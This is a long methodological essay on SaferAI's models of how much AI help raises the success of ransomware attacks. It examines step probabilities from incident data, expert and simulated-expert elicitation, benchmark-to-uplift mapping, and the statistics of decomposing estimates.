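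Few experts could say whether a correlation is 0.2 or 0.5, and the difference changes the total from 27% to 35%. That is a good reason to avoid copulas here, but a weaker reason to assume independence, which the workshop paper itself calls rarely justified. Experts could instead estimate the chance of passing each step among attempts that have passed every earlier one. This takes the same nine numbers as the present model and no correlations, but the expert has to judge how much better than average the remaining gangs are.

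## Where the step probabilities come from

SaferAI's staff set the baseline values in the ransomware model. They read published statistics, chose a likely value and a range for each tactic, and sent the finished model to one cybersecurity expert for review. The values for gangs with AI help came from human or simulated experts, who saw the baseline and estimated how much AI would change it. The baseline relies on incident data and the uplift estimates rely on benchmark scores, but both also involve a good deal of judgement.

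### What incident reports count

Murray and colleagues took their statistics from the security press, government agencies, police forces and companies that sell security products or advice. Most of these sources describe detected intrusions, most of which succeeded, but estimating a step probability also requires data on failed attempts.

Suppose 1,000 gangs are already inside a network and try to gain administrator rights. Each uses one of two techniques.

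| Technique | Gangs that try it | Gangs that succeed | Chance of success | Share of all successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dumping stored passwords | 800 | 200 | 25% | 67% |
| Exploiting a flaw | 200 | 100 | 50% | 33% |

Among the 300 successes, password dumping appears twice as often as exploits, although each attempt is half as likely to work. Uneven detection distorts the picture further. If investigators notice 60% of the successful password dumps but only 20% of the successful exploits, they write up 120 password dumps and 20 exploits, and password dumping appears in 86% of the reports.

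The chance of success can be recovered from the share of successes, but only with two more numbers:

P(success given technique) = share of successes × overall success rate / share of attempts

For password dumping, that is 0.67 × 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.25. Incident reports give a rough estimate of the first number, but the other two require a count of failures. Splitting tactics into techniques makes this worse, because the analyst needs a separate share of attempts for every technique and has fewer reported cases for each.

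Some of the figures behind the ransomware model have this problem. The 44% from Barracuda, cited under Lateral Movement, is the share of its detected ransomware attacks that were spotted through movement between machines. If Barracuda detected 90 of every 100 attacks, it would have caught about 40 this way. If it detected 50, it would have caught 22. For Discovery, Murray and colleagues cite the 48% of Barracuda's alerts in the first half of 2024 that concerned network reconnaissance, and for Execution the 6% of its alerts in early 2025 that concerned suspicious PowerShell scripts. These shares depend on how many other alerts there were. They show that defenders can see such activity, but they don't measure how often defenders stop it.

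Counts of attempts vary even more. One source lists 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. Murray and colleagues calculated that about 3,000 criminals would each have to make some 160,000 attempts a year to reach that total, and concluded that such counts may include every phishing email or scan. For one of their own estimates, they started with three or four known successes per person per year and assumed that 10% of attempts succeed, which gave about 35 attempts per person per year. That estimate can't be used to check the success rate, because it already assumes one.

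For Initial Access, a search for data on how often exploits work found none. The security company Qualys reported that over 7,000 flaws disclosed in 2023 had some published exploit code, but only 206, or 0.77% of all flaws disclosed that year, had code ready to use in attacks. A gang will choose from those 206, so an average success rate over all flaws would be far too low. The model's 60% is a judgement about a gang that chooses well.

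Expert review is the main safeguard. The companion paper describes a test in which SaferAI falsified three of the twelve probabilities sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This suggests he was paying attention, but the test covered only one person and three numbers, and he might not have noticed a 60% that should have been 45%. Murray and colleagues also acknowledge that a reviewer who starts from a finished model may stay too close to its values.

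### Tests against defences

Tests come closer to measuring success because the tester knows how many attempts there were. In MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations, staff imitate a known group's techniques against commercial security products and publish what each product detected or blocked. Companies that sell attack simulation run similar tests on their customers' live systems, using harmless versions of the techniques.

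Neither result can be used directly in the ransomware model. An alert doesn't stop an attack if the security team doesn't read it, as in the AvosLocker case. A blocked test is a single attempt, whereas a gang can change its tools and try again. And the companies that pay for simulations are probably better defended than the typical small business.

These tests work best on finely split techniques. A tester can run one way of dumping passwords on one version of Windows, but can't run "Privilege Escalation". Incident frequencies are useful as weights for combining the test results into a success rate for the whole tactic. In the example above, weighting the two success rates by their shares of attempts gives 0.80 × 0.25 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 30%, the correct figure. Weighting by shares of successes gives 33%, a much smaller error than reading the 67% share of successes as a chance of success.

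The ideal test for AI uplift would compare attackers with and without AI help against the same defences. Murray and colleagues point out that such studies are expensive, can't realistically be run with a top-priority state operation, and can only test AI systems that already exist. They relied on experts for what these studies couldn't cover.

### Asking nine experts

SaferAI used the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Experts estimate alone, discuss their answers to share evidence and clear up misunderstandings, then estimate alone again. They don't have to agree, and the organisers combine the second set of estimates mathematically.

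Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts SaferAI approached took part. They covered only the ransomware scenario and estimated only the values for attackers with AI help. Between rounds, they met online for a discussion led by superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions).

For each question, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those limits. People asked for a 90% range tend to make it too narrow, so under IDEA, experts choose the range first and then say how sure they are of it.

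Answering the 50 questions about the model's ten factors required 200 numbers and 50 written reasons per round, and took weeks or months. Six of the factors were probabilities, and the other four were the number of gangs, the attempts per gang, the ransom and the recovery cost. Splitting each probability in two would have raised the number of questions to 80 per round.

The rule of not asking about steps whose chance of success was already 85% or more saved 20 questions by removing Discovery, Collection, Command and Control, and Exfiltration. But the chance that all four steps succeed is only 59% (0.85 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85). If AI halved the chance of failure at each, the whole attack's chance of success would rise from 6.4% to 8.4%, and the model would leave out this increase. Splitting steps more finely makes the rule riskier. Privilege Escalation, at 70%, was included in the questions.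 If it were split into three required techniques at 89% each, its overall chance of success would still be about 70%, but all three would pass the threshold and nobody would ask how AI affects them.

### Where the experts disagreed

The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of gangs has no such limit.

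The experts' answers for Lateral Movement varied widely. Their discussion suggests this was because a gang can spread through a network either by exploiting flaws or by tricking staff. Some experts thought a fairly weak AI could help with tricking staff but only a strong one could help with exploiting flaws, which made it hard to give one number for both. Splitting the tactic into techniques might have helped, although neither benchmark tests the ability to trick people.

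At Execution, the experts disagreed about which gangs AI would help. Some thought it would help the weaker ones, while others said any established OC3 gang could already run its code. One point raised was that a few groups do most of the business, so helping the weak gangs might hardly change the average attack. Suppose five weak gangs make 40 attempts each and succeed at this step 30% of the time, while five strong gangs make 360 attempts each and succeed 70% of the time. The success rate is 50% averaged over gangs and 66% averaged over attempts. If AI lifted the weak gangs to 60%, the average over gangs would rise by 15 points and the average over attempts by three. The model multiplies the success rate by the number of attempts, so the question put to experts has to specify the average over attempts.

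Some experts put the probability of success at the Impact step near 100% for the most capable AI, arguing that a gang that has completed all the earlier steps knows the network and could hardly fail. They were right to estimate the probability on the assumption that the earlier steps had succeeded, but it's less clear that every expert did this for the other steps.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they should if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation between distance and width ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.80 for another, and averaged 0.38. Mistakes are likely with 50 questions to answer. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without considering it, and another gave the same answer at every level of AI ability.

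### From ranges to a distribution

Each answer has to become a probability distribution before a computer can combine it with the others. For step probabilities, SaferAI uses the beta distribution, which covers only values from 0 to 100% and can lean either way. Two numbers, α and β, set its shape:

- mean = α / (α + β)
- peak = (α − 1) / (α + β − 2)

The baseline ranges for Initial Access and Privilege Escalation both run from 25% (the 5th percentile) to 90% (the 95th). A beta distribution with α = 3 and β = 2 has almost exactly that range, with a mean of 60% and a peak at 67%. The model's likely values for the two steps are 60% and 70%, so the peak matches neither. A beta distribution has only two parameters, so it usually can't match both ends of a range and the likely value exactly.

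Experts tend to report the peak, the value that seems most likely to them, which can differ from the mean. If the uncertainties about the steps are independent, the mean of the total probability is the product of the steps' means. Using the mean of 60% instead of the peak of 70% for Privilege Escalation lowers the total from 6.4% to 5.5%.

The Monte Carlo simulation draws one value for each step from its distribution, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times (100,000 in the published results with simulated experts). With beta distributions close to the nine published baseline ranges, and with the steps' uncertainties treated as independent, the product averages a little over 5%, and nine out of ten results fall between roughly 1% and 13%. This range is much narrower than the 0.1% to 43% from multiplying all the low values or all the high ones, because independent errors partly cancel.

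Errors in the step estimates cancel less when one person is too optimistic throughout. Suppose one expert gives 80% for each of three steps and another gives 40%. Drawing each step from a randomly chosen expert gives an average total of 0.60³, or 21.6%. Keeping each expert's answers together gives the average of 51.2% and 6.4%, or 28.8%. SaferAI keeps them together, which preserves the disagreement between experts, but it still draws each step independently within one expert's answers. An expert unsure whether benchmark skills carry over to real attacks would be wrong about most steps in the same direction, and ignoring this makes the simulated range too narrow.

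SaferAI uses a PERT distribution for quantities. This is a version of the beta distribution with a lowest value a, a highest value b and a most likely value m, and its mean is (a + 4m + b) / 6. If the number of gangs ranged from 1 to 40 with a most likely value of 10, the mean would be 13.5. Multiplying the most likely values therefore tends to understate the number of gangs, while it overstates the chance that an attack succeeds.

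### Reading a benchmark score as a probability

To estimate uplift, SaferAI described an imaginary AI model by the hardest benchmark task it could reliably solve, and asked experts what a gang with full access to the model could do. They had to assume it could also solve every easier task. The companion paper defines "reliably" as more than nine times out of ten.

Murray and colleagues looked at two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and rejected all but Cybench and BountyBench, often because the others used multiple-choice questions or had another AI model mark the answers. They assigned BountyBench to Initial Access, Execution and Privilege Escalation, because its tasks resemble the work in those tactics. They assigned Cybench to Lateral Movement, because a few of its tasks involve several servers, and to Impact, because it has cryptography tasks. The match with Impact is weak, since the simulated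 experts thought that deploying ransomware is mostly routine system administration, to which skill in cryptography adds little.

Cybench tasks were easy to rank by difficulty because the benchmark records how long the fastest human team took on each. BountyBench has no such measure, so SaferAI had a language model rank 47 tasks in four ways, combined the rankings, and asked an expert to check a sample.

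Converting a real score into a level took more assumptions. The best BountyBench result that SaferAI knew of was from OpenAI's Codex, which had solved five of the tasks, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. Those ranks add up to 113, and the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so Murray and colleagues treated Codex as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had failed most of those and solved three much harder ones. The human experts had given estimates for only five tasks, so Murray and colleagues then had to round the result down to one of those. They chose a task that they say ranks 13th, but their list of selected tasks puts it 16th. If it ranks 16th, their rule should have picked the task ranked third, and the uplift based on the human estimates would be lower.

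For Cybench, they used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had solved about 20 tasks. That corresponds to a task that the fastest human team solved in 45 minutes. The nearest easier task given to the simulated experts took 43 minutes, but the nearest given to the human experts took 11. With only five levels, the model's estimate of the same AI's ability is therefore considerably lower when it uses the human experts' answers.

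These scores date from October 2025, so what SaferAI calls the state of the art is now a year old. The RAND experiments with Claude Code found that newer models solve hacking challenges that people with 2025 chatbots almost never solved. Anyone using the ransomware model today would first have to replace the scores. Replacing them stops helping once a model can solve every task, because further improvement no longer changes the benchmark score or the estimated uplift, even if gangs benefit from it. The companion paper therefore tells analysts to choose benchmarks on which the best models still score well below the maximum.

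### The pilot with one step

An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), shows how much estimates depend on what experts think a benchmark measures. It covers a single step, in which a criminal group that has already tricked an employee of a large company creates and installs malware. Professional forecasters had put the chance of success without AI at 25%. For each of five Cybench tasks, experts estimated the chance of success if the group used an AI model able to solve that task. The fastest human team had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours, depending on the task.

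Eleven of the twenty people invited agreed to come, and seven answered every question. Two of the seven had misunderstood what they were estimating, so the results are based on five people's answers. The participants worked in two groups and had 15 minutes per task, including discussion. The estimates rose to between 30% and 35% for the AI models of the time and to between 40% and 65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

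That last range is wide mostly because the two groups disagreed. For the fourth task, the three experts in one group ended at 55%, 60% and 60%, and the two in the other both ended at 33%. The average, 48%, matches no expert's estimate. The first group reasoned that many criminal groups have limited skills, so an AI model that can solve hard technical problems would help them a great deal. The second thought that competition tasks are isolated puzzles, while real malware has to work in a messy environment with many connected problems.

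Discussion brought the estimates within each group closer together. One expert in the first group moved from 40% to 55%. Since the groups never compared arguments, it's hard to tell how much of the gap between them was there at the start and how much came from discussion. If this step's probability were multiplied with those of other steps, using one group's estimate instead of the other's would change the result by a factor of about 1.8.

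Murray and colleagues concluded that benchmarks need to resemble the attack steps more closely, and that more competition-style tasks wouldn't settle the question. Finer steps are easier to match to a test because a benchmark usually measures one narrow skill, but for the later ransomware model there was no suitable test for Lateral Movement or extortion.

### Language models as experts

Nine experts took weeks or months to produce estimates for one scenario. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented people, including a malware analyst, a network defence specialist and a former intelligence officer. Each persona received the baseline and worked through the task before giving an estimate and a range. A second round didn't improve the answers, so SaferAI used only one round. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

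These are the simulated experts' most likely values for the ransomware steps. The middle column uses the AI scores of October 2025, and the last assumes an AI model that solves every benchmark task.

| Step | Baseline | AI of October 2025 | All tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial Access | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Execution | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Privilege Escalation | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Lateral Movement | 65% | 70% | 71% |
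| Impact | 80% | 82% | 84% |

If the four steps nobody was asked about stay at their baseline values, the chance that the whole attack succeeds rises from 6.4% to about 10%, and then to about 13%. The probability for Execution falls slightly in the last column, although an AI model that solves more tasks should never help less. Murray and colleagues found several such reversals, and suggest that the simulated experts may have reacted to how relevant a task looked rather than how difficult it was.

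They compared simulated and human answers on the ransomware scenario to see how far the simulated ones could replace the human ones. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human estimates gave a much larger total increase in risk, in some places more than ten times as large.

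The agreement on probabilities gives only limited reassurance. If 6% is a relative difference and all five steps in the table were off by that much in the same direction, the product would be off by 27% (1 − 0.94⁵). With more steps, the total error would be larger. The human estimates are also a weak standard, since they came from only nine people and nobody knows the true values. Both groups started from the same baseline, which would pull their answers together whether or not the baseline was right.

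The simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the humans, perhaps because five descriptions given to one language model don't produce five independent opinions. Narrower ranges can make AI appear to reduce risk. Suppose the baseline number of gangs has a range of 1 to 40, a most likely value of 10 and a mean of 13.5. If a simulated expert keeps the 10 but gives a range of 8 to 12, the mean falls to 10 and the estimated damage falls by about a quarter, even though nobody's view of what AI can do has changed. Murray and colleagues think this partly explains why the AI of 2025 seemed to lower the expected damage in the models of large-company ransomware and state espionage. They attribute the rest to the simulated experts' belief that unreliable tools would get in the way of skilled attackers.

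## When a finer split reduces the error

A model with nine steps replaces one hard judgement with nine easier ones. Each has its own error, and multiplying the estimates combines those errors. The result is more accurate than a direct estimate only if the easier judgements are accurate enough to make up for there being nine of them.

### Adding up the errors

Logarithms turn a product into a sum. For an attack with n steps,

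ln P = ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ

The error in an estimate can therefore be measured as the natural logarithm of the estimate divided by the true value. An exact estimate has an error of 0, one that is 10% too low has an error of −0.105, and one that is twice the true value has an error of 0.69. On this scale, the error in the total is the sum of the errors in the steps.

Bias is the average error, which differs from zero if the estimates lean one way. Spread is the standard deviation of the errors, or how far they typically scatter around that average. A spread of 0.3 means that estimates are typically off by a factor of about 1.35 in either direction, and a spread of 1 means a factor of about 2.7. The correlation r is 0 if the errors at two steps are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. If every step has bias b and spread s, and every pair of errors has correlation r, then:

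- bias of the total = nb
- variance of the total (its spread squared) = ns²(1 + (n − 1)r)

A direct estimate has its own bias B and spread S. Judged by average squared error, the split is better when

(nb)² + ns²(1 + (n − 1)r) < B² + S²

The correlation here is between the estimator's mistakes. Conditioning each step correctly accounts for the dependence between the steps, but the estimator may still be too optimistic about all of them.

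Suppose nobody is biased, a direct estimate has a spread of 1, and each of nine steps has a spread of 0.3.

| Correlation between errors | Spread of the nine-step total | Typical factor by which it is off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 2.5 |
| 0.03 | 1.00 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 1.21 | 3.3 |
| 0.3 | 1.66 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 2.70 | 15 |

The estimator judges each step more than three times as precisely as the whole attack. If the errors are independent, the nine-step total is still only slightly better than the direct estimate, and a correlation of 0.03 between the errors removes that advantage.

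Some correlation between errors is hard to avoid. The same SaferAI staff set all nine baseline values in the ransomware model, largely from security companies' reports. If those reports make attackers look more successful than they are, most of the nine values will be too high. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* warns that multiplying parts is especially sensitive to correlated errors.

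Errors can also offset each other. Suppose an estimator is unsure whether an isolated backup server lowers the probability of Lateral Movement or of Impact. Choosing the wrong one makes one step's probability too low and the other's too high by about the same factor, so their product is still about right. Disagreement about where a failure belongs has little effect on the overall estimate as long as each estimator counts it exactly once.

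Bias doesn't cancel in this way when every step is off in the same direction. If nine steps are each estimated 10% too low, their product is 0.9⁹ = 0.39 times the true value, which would turn the ransomware model's 6.4% into 2.5%. If each were 10% too high, the product would be 2.4 times the true value. A direct estimate of half the true value would be closer than either.

### Splitting one step in two

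Suppose an analyst divides a step with spread s into two required halves, each with spread t. The variance of their product is 2t²(1 + r), so the split reduces it only if

t < s / √(2(1 + r))

With two required parts, a split reduces the error only if t is less than 71% of s when the errors are independent, 62% when their correlation is 0.3, and 50% when it is 1. With three required parts, the limit is 58% for independent errors and 46% for a correlation of 0.3.

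In a longer chain, the limit is even lower because both halves also share errors with all the other steps. In the nine-step example with s = 0.3 and r = 0.3, splitting one step reduces the error only if each half has less than 53% of the original step's spread.

One half of a split may be harder to judge than the other. An analyst could divide Initial Access into the chance that the exploit works on the vulnerable software and the chance that nothing else at the company, such as a web application firewall, blocks it. A laboratory test could settle the first chance almost exactly. But if the expert's doubts were about the firewall, the test removes little of the error.

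Errors matter less for alternatives, because only one has to succeed. For the earlier pair of independent techniques with chances of 50% and 40%, a relative error in either chance changes the OR total by less than half that percentage. If both estimates have relative spread s and independent errors, the total has a relative spread of about 0.52s. Splitting a step into alternatives can therefore reduce the error even when the expert's spread for each alternative is nearly twice the spread for the whole step. This assumes that the analyst has allowed for companies that resist both techniques.

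### Dividing the cases instead of the sequence

*The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* (Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer, 1988) derives an expression for the random error in a recombined estimate from the characteristics of the component judgements, and calculates how much decomposition changes that error compared with asking directly. The expression covers only random error, so an analyst has to consider separately the bias that builds up along a chain.

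The split they studied divides the cases. An expert estimates the chance of success in each group of cases, and the analyst weights the answers by the size of the groups:

P = w × P(success in group 1) + (1 − w) × P(success in group 2)

Splitting Initial Access more finely could reduce the error in the ransomware model. Some gangs have a ready-to-use exploit, and others have only published demonstration code. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two groups are equally common and succeed 80% and 40% of the time, which averages to the model's 60%. The published range of 25% to 90% corresponds to a spread of about 20 percentage points, because the 5th and 95th percentiles of a bell curve are about 3.3 spreads apart. Suppose an expert's estimate for each group also has a spread of 20 points, with independent errors, and the share w has a spread of 10 points. The recombined estimate then has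 a spread of about 15 points. This rises to about 18 if the errors for the two groups have a correlation of 0.5, and to slightly above the original 20 if the correlation is 1.

Averaging over groups is therefore much safer than multiplying required steps. Judging each group only as accurately as the whole adds almost no error, as long as the groups' shares are roughly known. With nine required steps judged that accurately, the product would be very inaccurate.

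The same arithmetic gives absurd results when taken too far. If an analyst divides the gangs into 100 equal groups and keeps the independent spread of 20 points for each, the average has a spread of 2 points, although nobody has learned anything. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) criticises earlier analyses for holding the precision of the parts constant as the number of parts grew, which is unreasonable and for some quantities mathematically impossible. For example, a group that makes up 1% of all gangs can't have a share that is routinely 10 points off. Once precision varies with the number of groups, splitting never helps in some cases, always helps in others, and in others helps only near a best number of groups.

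The correction also applies to chains. If s is fixed, every added step seems to increase the error, but experts usually judge narrower steps more precisely, at least up to a point. The table uses invented spreads that fall quickly at first and then level off, as they might when an analyst runs out of evidence.

| Required steps | Spread of each step | Total if errors are independent | Total if r = 0.3 |
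|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 9 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 1.66 |
| 27 | 0.25 | 1.30 | 3.85 |

Three steps are best in both columns. Nine steps still beat a direct estimate when errors are independent, but not when they are correlated. In *On Decomposition and Aggregation Error in Estimation*, Mosleh and Bier (1992) argue that there is an optimum level of decomposition and give examples in which missing it causes significant inaccuracy. They add that how the analyst recombines the parts can also matter, as the choice between AND and OR does here.

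The choice of groups also matters because it affects both the average in each group and the variation left inside it, according to Andradòttir and Bier (1998) in *An analysis of decomposition for subjective estimation in decision analysis*. When the shares are fairly well known, their results closely resemble the rules for stratified sampling, in which a pollster divides a population into groups before drawing a sample. These groups work best when their members are alike. For estimating an attack's success, this favours dividing companies by a factor that strongly affects success and for which counts exist, such as whether accounts need a second login step.

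### Where the ransomware model is most uncertain

The formula needs a spread for each step, and the closest figures in the ransomware model are its published ranges. Using them assumes that a wide range means a large error. The ranges are the estimators' own statements of their uncertainty, and nobody has compared them with real outcomes.

The width of a range on the logarithmic scale is ln(high / low). If the errors are independent, each step's share of the total variance is its squared width divided by the sum of all nine squared widths.

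| Step | Range | Logarithmic width | Share of squared width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | 20–90% | 1.50 | 36.5% |
| Initial Access | 25–90% | 1.28 | 26.5% |
| Privilege Escalation | 25–90% | 1.28 | 26.5% |
| Lateral Movement | 50–80% | 0.47 | 3.6% |
| Impact | 60–90% | 0.41 | 2.7% |
| Discovery | 70–95% | 0.31 | 1.5% |
| Exfiltration | 70–90% | 0.25 | 1.0% |
| Collection | 75–95% | 0.24 | 0.9% |
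| Command and Control | 80–100% | 0.22 | 0.8% |

Execution, Initial Access and Privilege Escalation account for about nine tenths of the squared width. The total has a spread of 0.76, so the top of its 90% range is about 12 times the bottom, which agrees with the simulated range of roughly 1% to 13%. A direct estimate would be better only if its range, honestly stated, were narrower than this. If the errors had a correlation of 0.3, the top would be about 48 times the bottom, and a direct estimate with a spread of 1 would be better. The two methods have the same spread at a correlation of about 0.16.

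If better evidence halved the spread of Execution alone, the spread of the total would fall from 0.76 to 0.64. Knowing the six narrow steps exactly would lower it only from 0.76 to 0.72. Halving the spread of all three wide steps would lower it to 0.43.

Correlated errors don't change the ranking of the steps, but they spread the variance more evenly among them. With a correlation of 0.3, the three wide steps account for about three quarters of the variance instead of nine tenths.

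Overconfidence would make a bigger difference. Murray and colleagues say they made the range for Privilege Escalation large because they lacked good statistics, so the three wide ranges at least partly reflect a lack of knowledge. The narrow ranges may simply understate the uncertainty. If all six were three times too narrow, those steps would account for about half of the variance. The human experts' answers for Lateral Movement varied widely, which is a reason to doubt its narrow range, although their answers concerned attackers with AI help. The wide ranges could also be too wide. An estimator may have given Execution a range of 20% to 90% because well-defended companies stop most gangs and careless ones stop few, but that variation between companies tells us little about how far off the average is.

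The number of gangs adds more uncertainty to the estimate of yearly damage than any step in the attack does. Murray and colleagues put it between 1 and 40, a logarithmic width of 3.7, compared with 2.5 for the whole success probability. When their ranges for attempts per gang (75 to 500) and recovery cost ($0.3 million to $1.5 million) are included, the number of gangs accounts for about half of the total squared width and success probability for about a quarter. Using a different measure across all nine scenarios, they found that the four risk factors contribute about equally to the uncertainty.

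### Why the three widest steps stayed whole

Although the scenario allows only one technique for Initial Access, the step can still be divided by the quality of the exploit, as in the example above. Murray and colleagues cite Qualys's judgement that the 206 flaws with ready-to-use exploit code are highly likely to compromise a target. This is evidence about one of the two groups, but the share of attempts that use such code would still be a guess.

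For Execution, they write that alternatives exist but none seems particularly relevant to AI. This reason concerns uplift and has no bearing on the error in the baseline, to which Execution contributes more than any other step. The reason also fits poorly with their results, which suggest that Execution is one of the three tactics where AI helps attackers most across the nine models.

Dividing companies by their defences would probably suit Execution better than listing techniques. The model already cites a survey in which about half of companies had tools that combine security alerts from several systems, although the survey results don't show how many of those companies were small. Experts could estimate the gang's chance of success with and without such tools. MITRE's tests of security products could inform the estimate for companies that have the tools.

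The case for splitting is best for Privilege Escalation, which Murray and colleagues kept whole because they weren't sure there was much to gain. Their own notes join password dumping and exploits with OR, and describe exploits as a fallback for a gang that finds no usable password. An analyst can deal with the overlap by asking how often a gang that fails with one method goes on to succeed with the other:

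P = P(A) + (1 − P(A)) × P(B given that A failed)

If A has a 50% chance of success and B has a 40% chance after A fails, the step has a 70% chance of success. Suppose the expert's estimate for A has the same spread as the whole step had before the split, 0.39, the estimate for B is typically off by a factor of 2.2, and the errors are independent. The spread of the step still falls to about 0.28, and that of the whole attack falls from 0.76 to 0.71. The gain is small but requires only one more number in the baseline.

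Murray and colleagues suggest splitting later models differently, with finer questions about tactics that a gang uses repeatedly, such as Lateral Movement and Privilege Escalation. If each use became a required step, the strict limits would apply. With five uses and independent errors, each use would need a spread below 45% of the old one to reduce the error. Based on the published ranges, Privilege Escalation has about seven times as much error to remove as Lateral Movement.

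### The four splitting rules against the formula

The width of a tactic's range is a better test of whether to split it than its likely value. The rule against splitting tactics that almost always succeed excludes the right steps in this model, because the four steps at 85% or more contribute only 4% of the squared width. But if the range for Collection had been 40% to 98%, it would have contributed more than Lateral Movement and Impact together, and the rule would still have excluded it.

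The rule on good estimation keeps a tactic whole when nobody knows how the attacker would proceed. It comes closest to the formula because it depends on whether experts could judge the parts well. But Murray and colleagues apply it to Discovery, saying that uncertainty is large because a gang could use many different techniques, and then give Discovery a narrow range. Uncertainty about which technique a gang will use is different from uncertainty about whether it will succeed. If ten techniques would all work, an expert can have no idea which one the gang will choose and still be nearly sure that it will succeed.

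Including only essential techniques limits how many estimation errors are multiplied together. Leaving out a required step that succeeds 95% of the time makes the overall estimate 5% too high, while including it with an estimate that is typically 10% off usually adds a larger error. Leaving out many such steps, however, can be worse than including them. Omitting five makes the overall estimate 29% too high, a logarithmic error of 0.26, while including five with independent errors of 10% each adds a logarithmic spread of 0.22.

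The AI relevance rule is best judged on uplift, which it was meant to estimate. If a baseline value is too high but the expert correctly judges that AI raises the chance of success by a fifth, the baseline error cancels when the analyst divides the total with AI by the total without it. The analyst therefore can't use the ranges in the table to choose which tactics to split when estimating uplift. That choice requires a similar table of how unsure the experts were about AI's effect on each step, in which a tactic with a narrow baseline range, such as Lateral Movement, could well rank near the top.

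## Asking for the whole or for the parts

Whether estimating nine steps separately is more accurate than estimating the whole attack directly depends on how badly people misjudge each, and nobody knows the true values for cyber attacks. Psychologists have measured such errors using questions whose answers they could look up or calculate. Their participants were mostly students guessing almanac figures or the odds in simple games, so the results apply only loosely to security experts, but they show how large the errors can be and in which direction they tend to go.

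### Guessing quantities

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked 151 students to estimate quantities such as how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970. About half the students gave a single number. The others answered a chain of easier questions about the population, the size of families, how many families owned a camera, how many of those cameras were Polaroids, how much film each owner used and how much of it was colour. The typical direct answer was off by a factor of 5 to 21, depending on the group of students, while the typical decomposed answer was off by a factor of 2 to 7.

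Across five quantities and three groups of students, splitting did worse in one of 13 comparisons, and only slightly (off by a factor of 6.0 against 5.9). It helped most with quantities the students knew little about. Both methods got the number of American families roughly right, but 64% of the direct answers about tobacco production were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the decomposed ones.

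The hardest question was how many postcards Philadelphia schoolchildren had sent in for a radio contest. The answer was 66.5 million. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) admit in *Judgmental Decomposition* that the 1975 article misprinted this as 66.5 billion, and that other papers repeated the error without anyone objecting.

They suspected that splitting had worked mainly because it spared people from guessing very large numbers. To test this, they recruited 280 people and used ten quantities, six in the millions or billions and four of about 4,000 or less. The table shows the typical factor by which the answers were off.

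| Quantity | True value | Direct | Split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of the magazine TV Guide | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
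| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting helped with five of the six large quantities, although the gains for shoes and trousers were small enough to be due to chance. It did worse on three of the four small ones. It went wrong on the Argentine question because people's answers to each part varied as much as their answers to the whole question, so the parts were no easier to estimate, and multiplying them compounded the errors. MacGregor and Armstrong concluded that splitting was less widely useful than earlier work, including Armstrong's own, had suggested. They advise trying both versions on a small group first and keeping the direct question if its answers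 vary less.

Splitting clearly improved estimates of three large quantities, for which direct guesses were off by a factor of more than 30. An estimate of the ransomware gang's chance of success can't be that far off on the high side. If the true figure is 6.4%, even an answer of 100% is too high only by a factor of about 16, and few experts would say 50%. The attack success probability therefore seems closer to the quantities for which splitting gave mixed results. The yearly number of attempts is more like the wheat harvest, so SaferAI's split of it into gangs and attempts per gang has better support. Splitting might also help with a state attack that has a one in 100,000 chance, since MacGregor and Armstrong expected very small numbers to confuse people as much as very large ones, though they didn't test any.

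Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and conquer?*, asked people for a middle estimate and a range of values for each almanac quantity. Some people judged the quantity directly, some judged parts that the researchers had chosen, and some chose their own parts. Neither kind of splitting significantly improved the accuracy of the middle estimates or the realism of the ranges. Direct estimates tended to be too low and decomposed ones too high.

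MacGregor and Armstrong report that participants in that experiment found the parts easier to estimate than the whole. So an expert's feeling that a narrow question is easier is weak evidence that the final answer will be better.

### Judging a chain of events

If three spinners are each half black, the chance that all three stop on black is 12.5%. In *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, Fischhoff (1985) gave people 12 sets of three events, most of them drawn as spinners like these, with a joint chance of 12.5%, 1.6% or 0.2%. The chance of all three events can never exceed the chance of the least likely one, but only 22% of people kept to that limit in every set. Even those who mostly kept to it rated the 0.2% sets at 1% or more on average. They rated the 12.5% sets about ten times as likely as the 0.2% sets, when the true ratio is about 60.

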